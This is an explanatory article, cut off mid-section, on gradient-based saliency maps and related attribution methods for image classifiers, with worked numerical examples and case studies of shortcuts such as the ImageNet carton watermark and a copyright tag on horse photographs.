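# Gradient-based saliency maps as a way to find the image features a network uses

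## Why look for image features without naming them first

A gradient-based saliency map gives each pixel of an input picture a score for how strongly one output of a neural network responds to it. Researchers use these maps mostly on image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Displayed as a heatmap over the photograph, the scores highlight areas that may matter to the output, and researchers don't have to list possible features beforehand. Many other ways of studying a classifier start with such a list, which can omit an important feature.

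### Pixels, class scores and the input gradient

To a computer, a colour photograph is an array of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many of the classifiers discussed below were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Its most widely used version has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

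For a given photograph and class, such as "zebra", the input gradient is the set of derivatives of the class score with respect to every number in the image. If the derivative for one pixel value is 0.02, raising that value by a small amount raises the zebra score by about 0.02 times that amount. If the derivative is negative, the score falls. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes saliency maps as derivatives of a logit with respect to individual pixels.

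A single backward pass through the network gives the derivative of a chosen class score with respect to every pixel at once, using roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Finding the gradient by brute force would mean changing one input number, running the network again, noting the difference, and repeating this some 150,000 times. The backward pass is faster because a network is a stack of layers, each a fairly simple function of the one before. After an ordinary run from pixels to scores, the software calculates how the class score depends on the values in the last layer. It combines that with how those values depend on the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. This is the chain rule of calculus, applied layer by layer. Training uses the same procedure to compute the derivatives of the network's error with respect to its internal weights, so anyone who can train a network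 can also compute its input gradients.

### A feature that was on nobody's list

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for correct labels. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that if most cars in the training photographs stand in front of a highway, nothing stops the network from learning the highway instead of the car. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

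The ImageNet class "carton" contains a shortcut that hardly anyone would guess. Many of its training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the characters name carton factories or their contact people. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the images held back for testing, has the watermark. The widely used classifier ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those photographs correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

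Li and colleagues then stamped a similar watermark on every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The wording hardly seems to matter, since their stamp repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut" and named no factory. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models they tested.

The effect extends to many classes besides cartons. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of seven Chinese characters to 998 photographs and checked which class scores in 20 ImageNet networks separated the marked copies from the clean ones. Nearly all the networks had some such scores, and GoogLeNet, an older classifier, had as many as 285 out of 1,000. The affected classes across the networks included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". A score can separate the two sets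 without changing any prediction, so these counts overstate the practical harm, but they give an idea of how many classes an unnoticed mark can affect.

Newer models vary in whether watermarks mislead them. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a test in which class names were deliberately stamped on the training images, and measures how much a misleading name then lowered accuracy. The watermarks lowered accuracy for classifiers built on CLIP and SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, but not for DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

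Attribution maps, which assign importance scores to pixels, revealed the carton watermark. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) computed these maps for the images of each class using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network by its own rules instead of using the plain gradient. An algorithm grouped similar maps, and the researchers looked at the groups that stood apart. In the "carton" class, they found the Chinese characters. Li and colleagues, who present the watermark as a new discovery, illustrate it with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. Neither team needed to suspect a watermark beforehand. A method that tests listed concepts would have found it only if someone had put "Chinese watermark" on the list.

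### Testing a concept by name

The best-known listing method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the "zebra" score. She runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network. At a hidden layer, a stage between the pixels and the scores, each photograph becomes a long list of numbers, which she can treat as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. She then fits a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

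The next step is again a derivative. For one zebra photograph, how fast does the zebra score rise if the hidden layer's values move a little in the striped direction? In symbols the sensitivity is

S = ∇h · v,

where v is the concept vector, scaled to length one, and ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the hidden layer's values. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 means that in nine zebra photographs out of ten, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Any set of images yields some direction, even a set picked at random, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit many times, typically 500, with fresh random photographs. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

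TCAV and the input gradient both differentiate a class score, but the input gradient does so with respect to each pixel separately, while TCAV does so along one direction that a person chose.

The method needs little data. Thirty photographs per concept were enough for Kim and colleagues to find that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. They also found the concept "female" highly relevant to "apron", one of the classes that Bykov and colleagues later found to be sensitive to Chinese watermarks. An analyst who tested gender on that class would have found a significant result without learning about the watermarks.

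Concept bottleneck models build a list of predefined concepts into the network. One part scores the image on each concept, and another computes the class from those scores, so a person can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes. According to *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the concepts in existing models of this type often don't correspond to the relevant parts of the image.

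### "Where" and "what"

A concept method can test whether stripedness matters to the class "zebra" as a whole, giving one number and a significance test. It requires a list of concepts and example images for each. Anders and colleagues conclude that such methods measure only effects that somebody already knows or expects, which limits their use for discovery. A saliency map needs no list, but it gives only locations in the image.

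In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) present a map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map marks the bird's head, above all the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour of these parts, their shape, or both were decisive. Maps for other birds also almost always mark the head or upper body.

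Achtibat and colleagues' second example is a network that estimates age from faces. The map marks the area around the eyes for three different people, but a closer analysis of the network's internal units suggested that the network had used different features for each: a child's large irises and round eyes, a young adult's eyebrows and the visible white of the eye, and the wrinkles of a person over 60. This analysis splits a map into one map per internal unit and shows other images in which the same unit was important, which helps identify the feature as well as its location. People still have to decide what those images have in common, and Achtibat and colleagues say that their own labels are subjective.

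The word "feature" obscures the difference between a region of an image and a pattern within it. A saliency map scores pixels, and a viewer groups the high-scoring pixels into a region. The network may be responding to a pattern, such as redness or a type of edge, that is only one of many things in that region.

Kim and colleagues had two complaints about saliency maps. Each map covers a single picture, so drawing a conclusion about a whole class means going through the pictures one at a time. The user also can't control which concept a map picks up. For example, if the maps of two cat photographs both mark the ears, one more brightly than the other, it is unclear how important ears are to "cat". The clustering that Anders and colleagues used partly addresses the first complaint, although a person still has to inspect the clusters. The lack of control is harder to call purely a defect, because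 it also allowed researchers to find a watermark they hadn't asked about.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well people read maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom, which in some training sets was often wrong. Accuracy on photographs without captions gave a rough measure of whether a network used the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at maps from two of these networks and rated the importance of each cue. Participants identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study was small, covered two kinds of map, and tested the readers along with the maps, so it does not prove that the maps' scores were wrong. It does give good reason to distrust impressions formed from a few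 heatmaps.

Concept methods also have trouble with faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what produces the output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) examined seven methods that discover concepts automatically. The concepts, weighted by their stated importance, did not add up to the network's real outputs for any of the seven. The best method on an object classification task was a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses internal values through a small number of active units. Its top choice agreed with the network's 99.2% of the time, but it put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The test covers only the last layer of a network and does not include TCAV, where a person names the concept.

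*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested scores for named concepts on a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a certain artifact, the outline of a microscope lens, during training. In the audit images, the lens appeared mostly with melanoma. The classifier cannot have learned to rely on the lens, yet scores based on concept activation vectors gave it considerable importance. In such images, a direction that separates "lens" from "no lens" is partly a direction for melanoma, which the network does represent. For a timestamp that was also absent from training, one version of the score varied between 0.5% and 11% depending on the set of audit images.

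Rane and colleagues propose a measure that avoids most of these false alarms. It also quantifies how much of a layer's variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder can mean that the list is incomplete, but it doesn't show what is missing.

The vectors also depend on choices with no obviously right answer. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that the images an analyst picks to represent the absence of the concept can greatly change the vector. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) cites earlier findings that the choice of layer, the example images and the concept's position in the picture also matter.

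### From a highlighted area to a tested claim

If the watermark has the highest scores in a saliency map of a carton photograph, we still need to answer three separate questions before concluding that the network relies on the watermark.

Interpreting a saliency map requires knowing what the software computed, because the bare input gradient and the various quantities derived from it can mark different areas of the same photograph. It also requires checking whether the map is faithful. If a network that ignored watermarks would have produced much the same map, the map is no evidence that a network relies on them, however sensible it looks. The highlighted area alone is not a claim that could turn out false, so the reader also has to work out what must be added to make it one.

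Li and colleagues treated the watermark as something either present or absent and stamped it on photographs that lacked it. If the network had ignored the mark, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. The saliency map had given them a location, but the researchers came up with the idea that any Chinese watermark would have the same effect, whatever its wording. They needed the altered photographs to test that idea.

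## How a gradient becomes a saliency map

Turning an input gradient into a picture takes several steps, and the common methods differ in the derivatives they start from. Some maps show how the class score would respond to a small change in each pixel, while others divide the score among the pixels. A pixel can rank highest on one kind of map and have a value of zero on the other.

### The plain gradient map

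Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model simple enough to read directly. Let the class score be a weighted sum of the pixel values, plus a constant:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The weight w₁ is how much the score rises when the first pixel's value rises by one. Simonyan and his co-authors used the absolute value of each weight as the importance of its pixel. In a linear model, this ranks the pixels in the same order for every image.

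In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there are no such fixed weights. Close to one particular image, though, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives the weights of that model. For an image a and a very similar image x,

S(x) ≈ S(a) + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ at a.

These weights are the input gradient. Ranking pixels by the size of their derivatives therefore extends the method for linear models to a deep network, with a separate ranking for each image.

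A colour pixel has three derivatives, and the map needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value:

M = max(|∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green|, |∂S/∂blue|)

A pixel with derivatives of 0.01, −0.04 and 0.02 gets a score of 0.04, the largest of the three absolute values. The whole map takes a single backward pass and needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. For the pictures in "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks", Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. They also describe the highest-scoring pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the class score most. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in photographs. That expectation is an empirical guess, since it doesn't follow from the derivation.

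It matters that S is the class score and not the probability. A network can raise the probability of "zebra" by lowering the scores of other classes, as Simonyan and colleagues point out when they explain why a related technique of theirs uses scores. The same concern applies to maps. If P is the probability of class c, its derivative with respect to a pixel is

∂P/∂x = P · (∂S/∂x − the probability-weighted average of ∂S/∂x over all classes).

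A map of the probability therefore mixes in the gradients of all 1,000 classes. When the network gives its predicted class a probability close to 1, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel and the map shrinks towards zero.

### An example with four pixels

Take an image of four grey pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the class score

S = 3·min(1, x₁ + x₂) + x₃ + 2·x₄.

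Pixels 1 and 2 stand for a feature that appears twice, like two stripes on a zebra. Either one at full brightness adds all 3 points to S, and the other then adds nothing. The image is x = (1, 1, 1, 0), so S = 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

The gradient is (0, 0, 1, 2). Pixels 1 and 2 get zero because their sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to either has no effect. Yet this pair contributes three of the score's four points, and blacking out both pixels would cut the score to 1. This is called saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer change the score.

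*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU, the most common building block in image networks of that period, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, even though x is the function's only input.

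Pixel 4, by contrast, is black and contributes nothing to the score of 4, but it has the largest derivative, because brightening it would raise the score faster than brightening any other pixel. The gradient measures how much a small change in a pixel would change the score, whether or not the pixel is lit.

The gradient is exactly right about infinitesimal changes to single pixels. In this example, it is also right about some fairly large changes. Brightening pixel 4 from 0 to 0.1 raises the score by exactly 0.2, and dimming pixel 1 by 0.1 leaves the score at 4. The prediction fails only when the sum of pixels 1 and 2 drops below 1. The mistake is to use the gradient to judge how much each pixel contributed to the score, when it measures how the score would respond if that pixel changed. The two can differ even when the score is purely linear. For example, pixels 3 and 4 have weights of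 1 and 2, but they contribute 1 and 0.

### Dividing up the score

The cheapest way to estimate contributions is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel:

gradient times input = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values makes sense for a linear model, where weight times value is what a pixel adds to the total. Doing this in a deep network assumes that the slope at the image would stay the same if the pixels faded to black. It still takes one backward pass. For the four pixels it gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The black pixel no longer gets any credit, but the saturated pair still gets zero, and the contributions sum to 1 even though the score is 4.

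One standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to discover the carton watermark, reduces to gradient times input on a ReLU network without constant terms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this among the known equivalences between methods.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by collecting slopes along the way. The user first picks a baseline x′, a reference image that stands for the absence of features, usually all black. The method then follows a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. With a black baseline, this means a series of copies that brighten from black to the original. At each point it computes the gradient, and then it averages:

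IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the copy at stage α is (α, α, α, 0). Pixels 1 and 2 sum to 2α, which stays under the cap until α reaches one half. Their derivatives are both 3 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so each averages 1.5. The full map is (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0), which adds up to 4.

That sum is no accident. Along the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over pixels of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the derivative. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from start to finish gives the total change:

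Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. A value of 1.5 means 1.5 points added to the score, and a negative value means points lost. The plain gradient's values don't add up to such a total.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 gradient computations usually came within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking the total. With five steps, the four-pixel map is (1.2, 1.2, 1, 0), which adds up to only 3.4, so the user knows to take more steps. With 25 steps, the total is 3.88. Gradient times input is the same calculation with a single step and a black baseline.

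Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. If the path brightened pixel 1 fully before changing pixel 2, pixel 1 would get all three points and the map would be (3, 0, 1, 0), which also adds up to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable pixels alike, which is a good reason to prefer it. They acknowledge that other reasonable rules divide the credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over every order in which the inputs can be switched on gives each input half. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

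The baseline matters more. With a white baseline, the same score and image give (0, 0, 0, −2). White scores 6 and the image scores 4, and the drop is entirely due to pixel 4 being dark. A mid-grey baseline gives (0, 0, 0.5, −1), where the saturated pair again gets zero because two grey pixels already reach the cap. Each of the three maps correctly attributes the difference in score between the image and its baseline, but a reader who sees only the heatmap can't tell which baseline was used.

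Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and produces a near-zero output from the network, and they consider black a natural choice for photographs. But where a pixel equals the baseline, the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero, so a black ball on a white background would never show up, however much the network relied on it. Sarpong and Commey describe several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the photograph and an average over many baselines drawn from the training images. Choosing a baseline means deciding what it means for a feature to be missing, and nothing in the network helps with that decision.

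### Averaging out the noise

Plain gradient maps of real photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the sky and grass. Training does not push the derivatives to vary smoothly, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that they fluctuate too fast, as the image changes slightly, for their values at any one image to mean much. They gradually changed one photograph into a copy with added noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel rose and fell by amounts that were large compared with the biggest derivative in the image.

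Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is any gradient-based map, and each copy gets fresh Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues suggest noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, so the method needs about 50 backward passes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with about 50 samples and 5% to 20% noise.

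SmoothGrad's average still measures sensitivity, but over a small neighbourhood of the photograph instead of at one point. Programs that offer SmoothGrad can average either signed derivatives or absolute values, which give different results. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed derivatives gives the exact gradient of a slightly blurred version of the score function. Their formula for the method averages absolute values, and the result is no longer the gradient of any blurred version of that function.

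This much smoothing also does not fix saturation. In the four-pixel example with 20% noise, pixels 1 and 2 together fall below the cap in only about one noisy copy in 5,000, so their average derivative is about 0.0006 and the map is still almost exactly (0, 0, 1, 2).

Researchers have not settled whether the speckle should be removed. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. They had no ground truth, so they judged their maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images. The 2025 paper still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. A cleaner map is easier to read, which supports its plausibility but does not show that it is faithful to the network.

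### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Normally, a ReLU that was active for the image passes the derivative down unchanged, and an inactive one passes down zero. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) added the condition that the value arriving from above must also be positive, so every ReLU sets negative values to zero. This was meant to show which patterns in an image excite a chosen unit, without interference from whatever inhibits it. The maps are very crisp and take one backward pass to compute.

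Springenberg and colleagues say that their method, guided backpropagation, does not compute a true gradient. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU on and every derivative positive. The map therefore shows evidence for the output and leaves out the evidence against it, which an ordinary gradient would subtract.

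As a result, the guided backpropagation map depends on how the network computes its function. The capped term in the four-pixel score can be built with one ReLU, as 3 − 3·ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), or with two, as 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). These are the same function for pixel values from 0 to 1. In the one-ReLU network the unit is off, and guided backpropagation gives (0, 0, 1, 2). In the two-ReLU network both units are on. The ordinary gradient of the capped term is then 3 − 3 = 0 for each of the first two pixels, but guided backpropagation discards the −3, so the map becomes (3, 3, 1, 2). Other failures of the method are described under the checks that a map should pass.

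The table collects the results for the four pixels.

| Method | Map | What each number measures | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0, 1, 2) | Response to a tiny change in the pixel | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Share of the score, if the present slope held all the way to black | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0) | Share of the score difference from a black image | 20 to 300 |
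| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | (0, 0, 0, −2) | Share of the score difference from a white image | 20 to 300 |
| SmoothGrad, 20% noise | about (0, 0, 1, 2) | Average response near the image | about 50 |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0, 1, 2) or (3, 3, 1, 2) | Strength of the all-positive routes | 1 |

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is not in the table because it doesn't compute the gradient all the way back to the pixels. It works on convolutional networks, in which each layer produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, each grid is 7 by 7, so one cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph.

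The method runs the backward pass only as far as this layer. For each feature map Aᵏ, it averages the derivative of the class score over all Z positions, which gives the pattern a single weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ(i, j))

Finally, the software scales the values to between 0 and 1 and stretches the small grid over the photograph. The method takes less computation than one full backward pass. An older method, class activation mapping, required the network's final layers to have a particular design. *Grad-CAM* (2016) generalises it to any convolutional network without altering or retraining the network, which helps explain its popularity.

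Each value is a sensitivity multiplied by an activation, so Grad-CAM resembles gradient times input at a layer where the "inputs" are learned patterns. But Grad-CAM averages the sensitivities across each feature map before multiplying, so a cell's value is not its share of the score. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with activation 1, and the score's derivative is 0 at the left cell and 4 at the right one. The average is 2, so Grad-CAM marks the cells equally, although the score doesn't respond to the left one. HiResCAM, a variant, skips the averaging and multiplies cell by cell, which gives 0 and 4.

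The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows such differences on a real photograph. It applies three methods to a picture of a dog with a book, which the network VGG-16 classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the area of the book. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods make different choices about baselines, paths and the like, their disagreement reflects those choices and gives little information about the network. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the network used the book.

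### Choices between the numbers and the picture

After all this a program still has to draw something, and here mathematics gives little guidance.

Smilkov and colleagues found that taking absolute values of the gradient gave clearer maps for ImageNet. Their explanation is plausible: the derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a bright ball on a dark one, but both are evidence for "ball". The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard data set. It can also matter in photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, which absolute values would have merged into a single bright blob.

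Methods differ in how they combine the three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, while Sundararajan and colleagues aggregate attributions across the channels. If the derivatives for a pixel are 0.03 for red, −0.03 for green and 0 for blue, the largest absolute value is 0.03 but the sum is zero. Summing can therefore hide a pixel whose hue matters to the network.

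A few pixels usually have derivatives far above the rest, and a colour scale that includes them may leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. Programs also commonly rescale each map so that its highest value is 1. Rescaling makes the map legible but discards the overall size of the derivatives, so a class score that barely responds to anything in the photograph gets a heatmap as vivid as one that responds strongly. In the four-pixel example, the rescaled gradient is (0, 0, 0.5, 1), and the brightest spot on the map is at the black pixel.

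Some displays multiply the saliency map by the photograph. This step is part of the definition of gradient times input, but it also makes the picture look sharper, because edges in the photograph reappear in the map whether or not the network uses them. Sundararajan and colleagues displayed Integrated Gradients by scaling the photograph's pixels, and judged that the results reflected distinctive features of the image better than gradient times input did. Both sets of pictures contained detail from the photographs, so their sharpness alone is weak evidence about either method.

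### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the photograph into square patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Attention weights set how much information each patch takes from each of the others. A common model, ViT-B/16, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 196 patches for a standard image. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only derivatives, so they work on transformers without changes. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the last convolutional layer, usually the patch values of a late layer arranged in a grid.

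Other methods use the attention weights. Attention rollout averages each layer's matrix of weights with the identity matrix, to account for information that stays in its patch, and multiplies the results across layers. This calculation doesn't use a class score, so it gives the same map for "dog" and "cat". LeGrad, from 2025, makes the map depend on the class by using the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights. Other methods adapt relevance propagation to transformers, or avoid gradients by removing patches and measuring how the output changes.

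*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Its main test deletes pixels from most to least important and averages the class probability along the way. It also inserts pixels into a blank image in the same order and takes the same average. A good ranking makes the probability fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion, so the insertion average minus the deletion average should be large. The table shows this difference for the predicted class on ViT-B/16 and on ViT-B/32, which has larger patches.

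| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Seconds per map (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.296 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.369 | 0.365 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.400 | 0.358 | 0.006 |
| MDA (searches for the best patch order) | 0.456 | 0.397 | 13.6 |
| TIS (removes sets of patches) | 0.496 | 0.439 | 1.17 |
| AHA (a trained explainer) | 0.473 | 0.418 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.527 | 0.482 | 0.547 |

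AHA, the method Schinagl and colleagues propose, performs best. It is a separate network that takes the photograph as input and outputs a map in one pass. They trained it by gradient descent to do well on deletion and insertion, and the same training can continue for a few steps on the photograph being explained. Of the methods that need no training, TIS performs best and LeGrad is the fastest. Integrated Gradients, now nine years old, still performs respectably and does slightly better than LeGrad on the model with larger patches.

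AHA has an obvious advantage when methods are scored on its own training objective. Schinagl and colleagues also tested it on measures it was not trained for, and it mostly did well. TIS beats it on ViT-B/16, though, in a test that dims the photograph according to the map and measures how much of the class probability remains. AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, while most of its rivals produce blocks. Some of this close fit may come from AHA's own image-recognition backbone, DINOv3, and not from the classifier under study.

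Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels, so AHA learns a ranking. Unlike the values from older methods, an AHA value of 0.8 is not a derivative or a contribution to the class score, and the values don't have to add up to a set total.

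## What saliency maps have revealed and missed

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in the localisation part of the ImageNet challenge, which required programs to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs on which all five failed. The network behind the maps had learned from class labels alone, without any boxes.

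A map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, while the box has to enclose all of it, so the team used colour to find the rest. They took the colours of the pixels above the map's 95th percentile as typical of the object, and the colours of those below the 30th percentile as typical of the background. A segmentation algorithm then used these colours to split the photograph into object and background, and the team drew the box around the largest connected object region.

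The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike the maps, had been trained for localisation. The maps still did better than the team's fully supervised 2012 entry, which had an error of 50.0% on the same data. Misclassification probably accounts for a good part of the 46.4%, since the network left the correct class out of its top five on 17.7% of validation photographs.

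Large derivatives led to the object in more than half of the photographs, although nobody had specified where it was. This is decent evidence that the maps contain more than noise, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a map scores well in the contest by marking the object, whatever the network relies on. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map marks the water and scores badly, even though that is the useful map for someone looking for shortcuts.

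### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

The best-known study of this kind includes such a map. Its title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the facial expressions of the people questioning him and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces. Machine learning researchers now use the name for models that get the right answer through a shortcut.

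Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that feeds statistics about small image patches to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. They were compared on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the photographs of a class above the rest. The two models scored almost the same on horses, 80.45% and 81.60%, so the scores gave no reason to suspect a problem.

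The team computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The deep network's maps marked the horse and rider, but for some photographs the older classifier's maps marked mainly the lower left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. The team then checked the data and found such tags on about 20% of the horse photographs.

They then edited photographs to check. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier detected a horse. So the classifier needed the tag to recognise the horse in that photograph, and the tag can make it detect a horse where there is none. A few edited photographs don't establish how often this happens, but they do rule out the possibility that the bright corner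 was a quirk of the map.

The same classifier recognised boats largely by water in the lower part of the picture. Given a shipwreck on dry land, it chose "aeroplane".

### Grouping the maps

To avoid reading maps one at a time, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, the kind of grouping that later picked out the carton watermark. It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every photograph of a class.
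2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them by similarity with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix recording how similar each map is to the others.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which suggests that the maps fall into well-separated groups, and inspect those groups.

For horses, the analysis produced four groups. The maps marked a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding competition equipment in another. In the other two they marked the source tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. The algorithm compares where the scores lie, so it can split one feature into two groups if the feature appears in two places.

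SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their borders. This usually added strips of plain blue to aeroplane photographs, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they earlier looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

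These successes came from relevance propagation, and the plain gradient might not reproduce them. The version of relevance propagation used on the deep network treats positive and negative contributions differently, so it doesn't reduce to gradient times input as the simple form does. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with gradient maps on networks that played the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. With training, the networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. The relevance assigned to the tunnel rose as this strategy developed. The gradient maps assigned the tunnel nothing, so anyone using only those maps would have missed the strategy. The gradient maps also marked the area around the ball more than the ball itself, which fits what a derivative measures, because moving the ball slightly would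 change the predicted score most.

### Text on chest X-rays

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of patients were available. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a public GitHub collection of COVID and non-COVID cases. PubMedCLIP, an existing medical model, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to detect COVID from those numbers.

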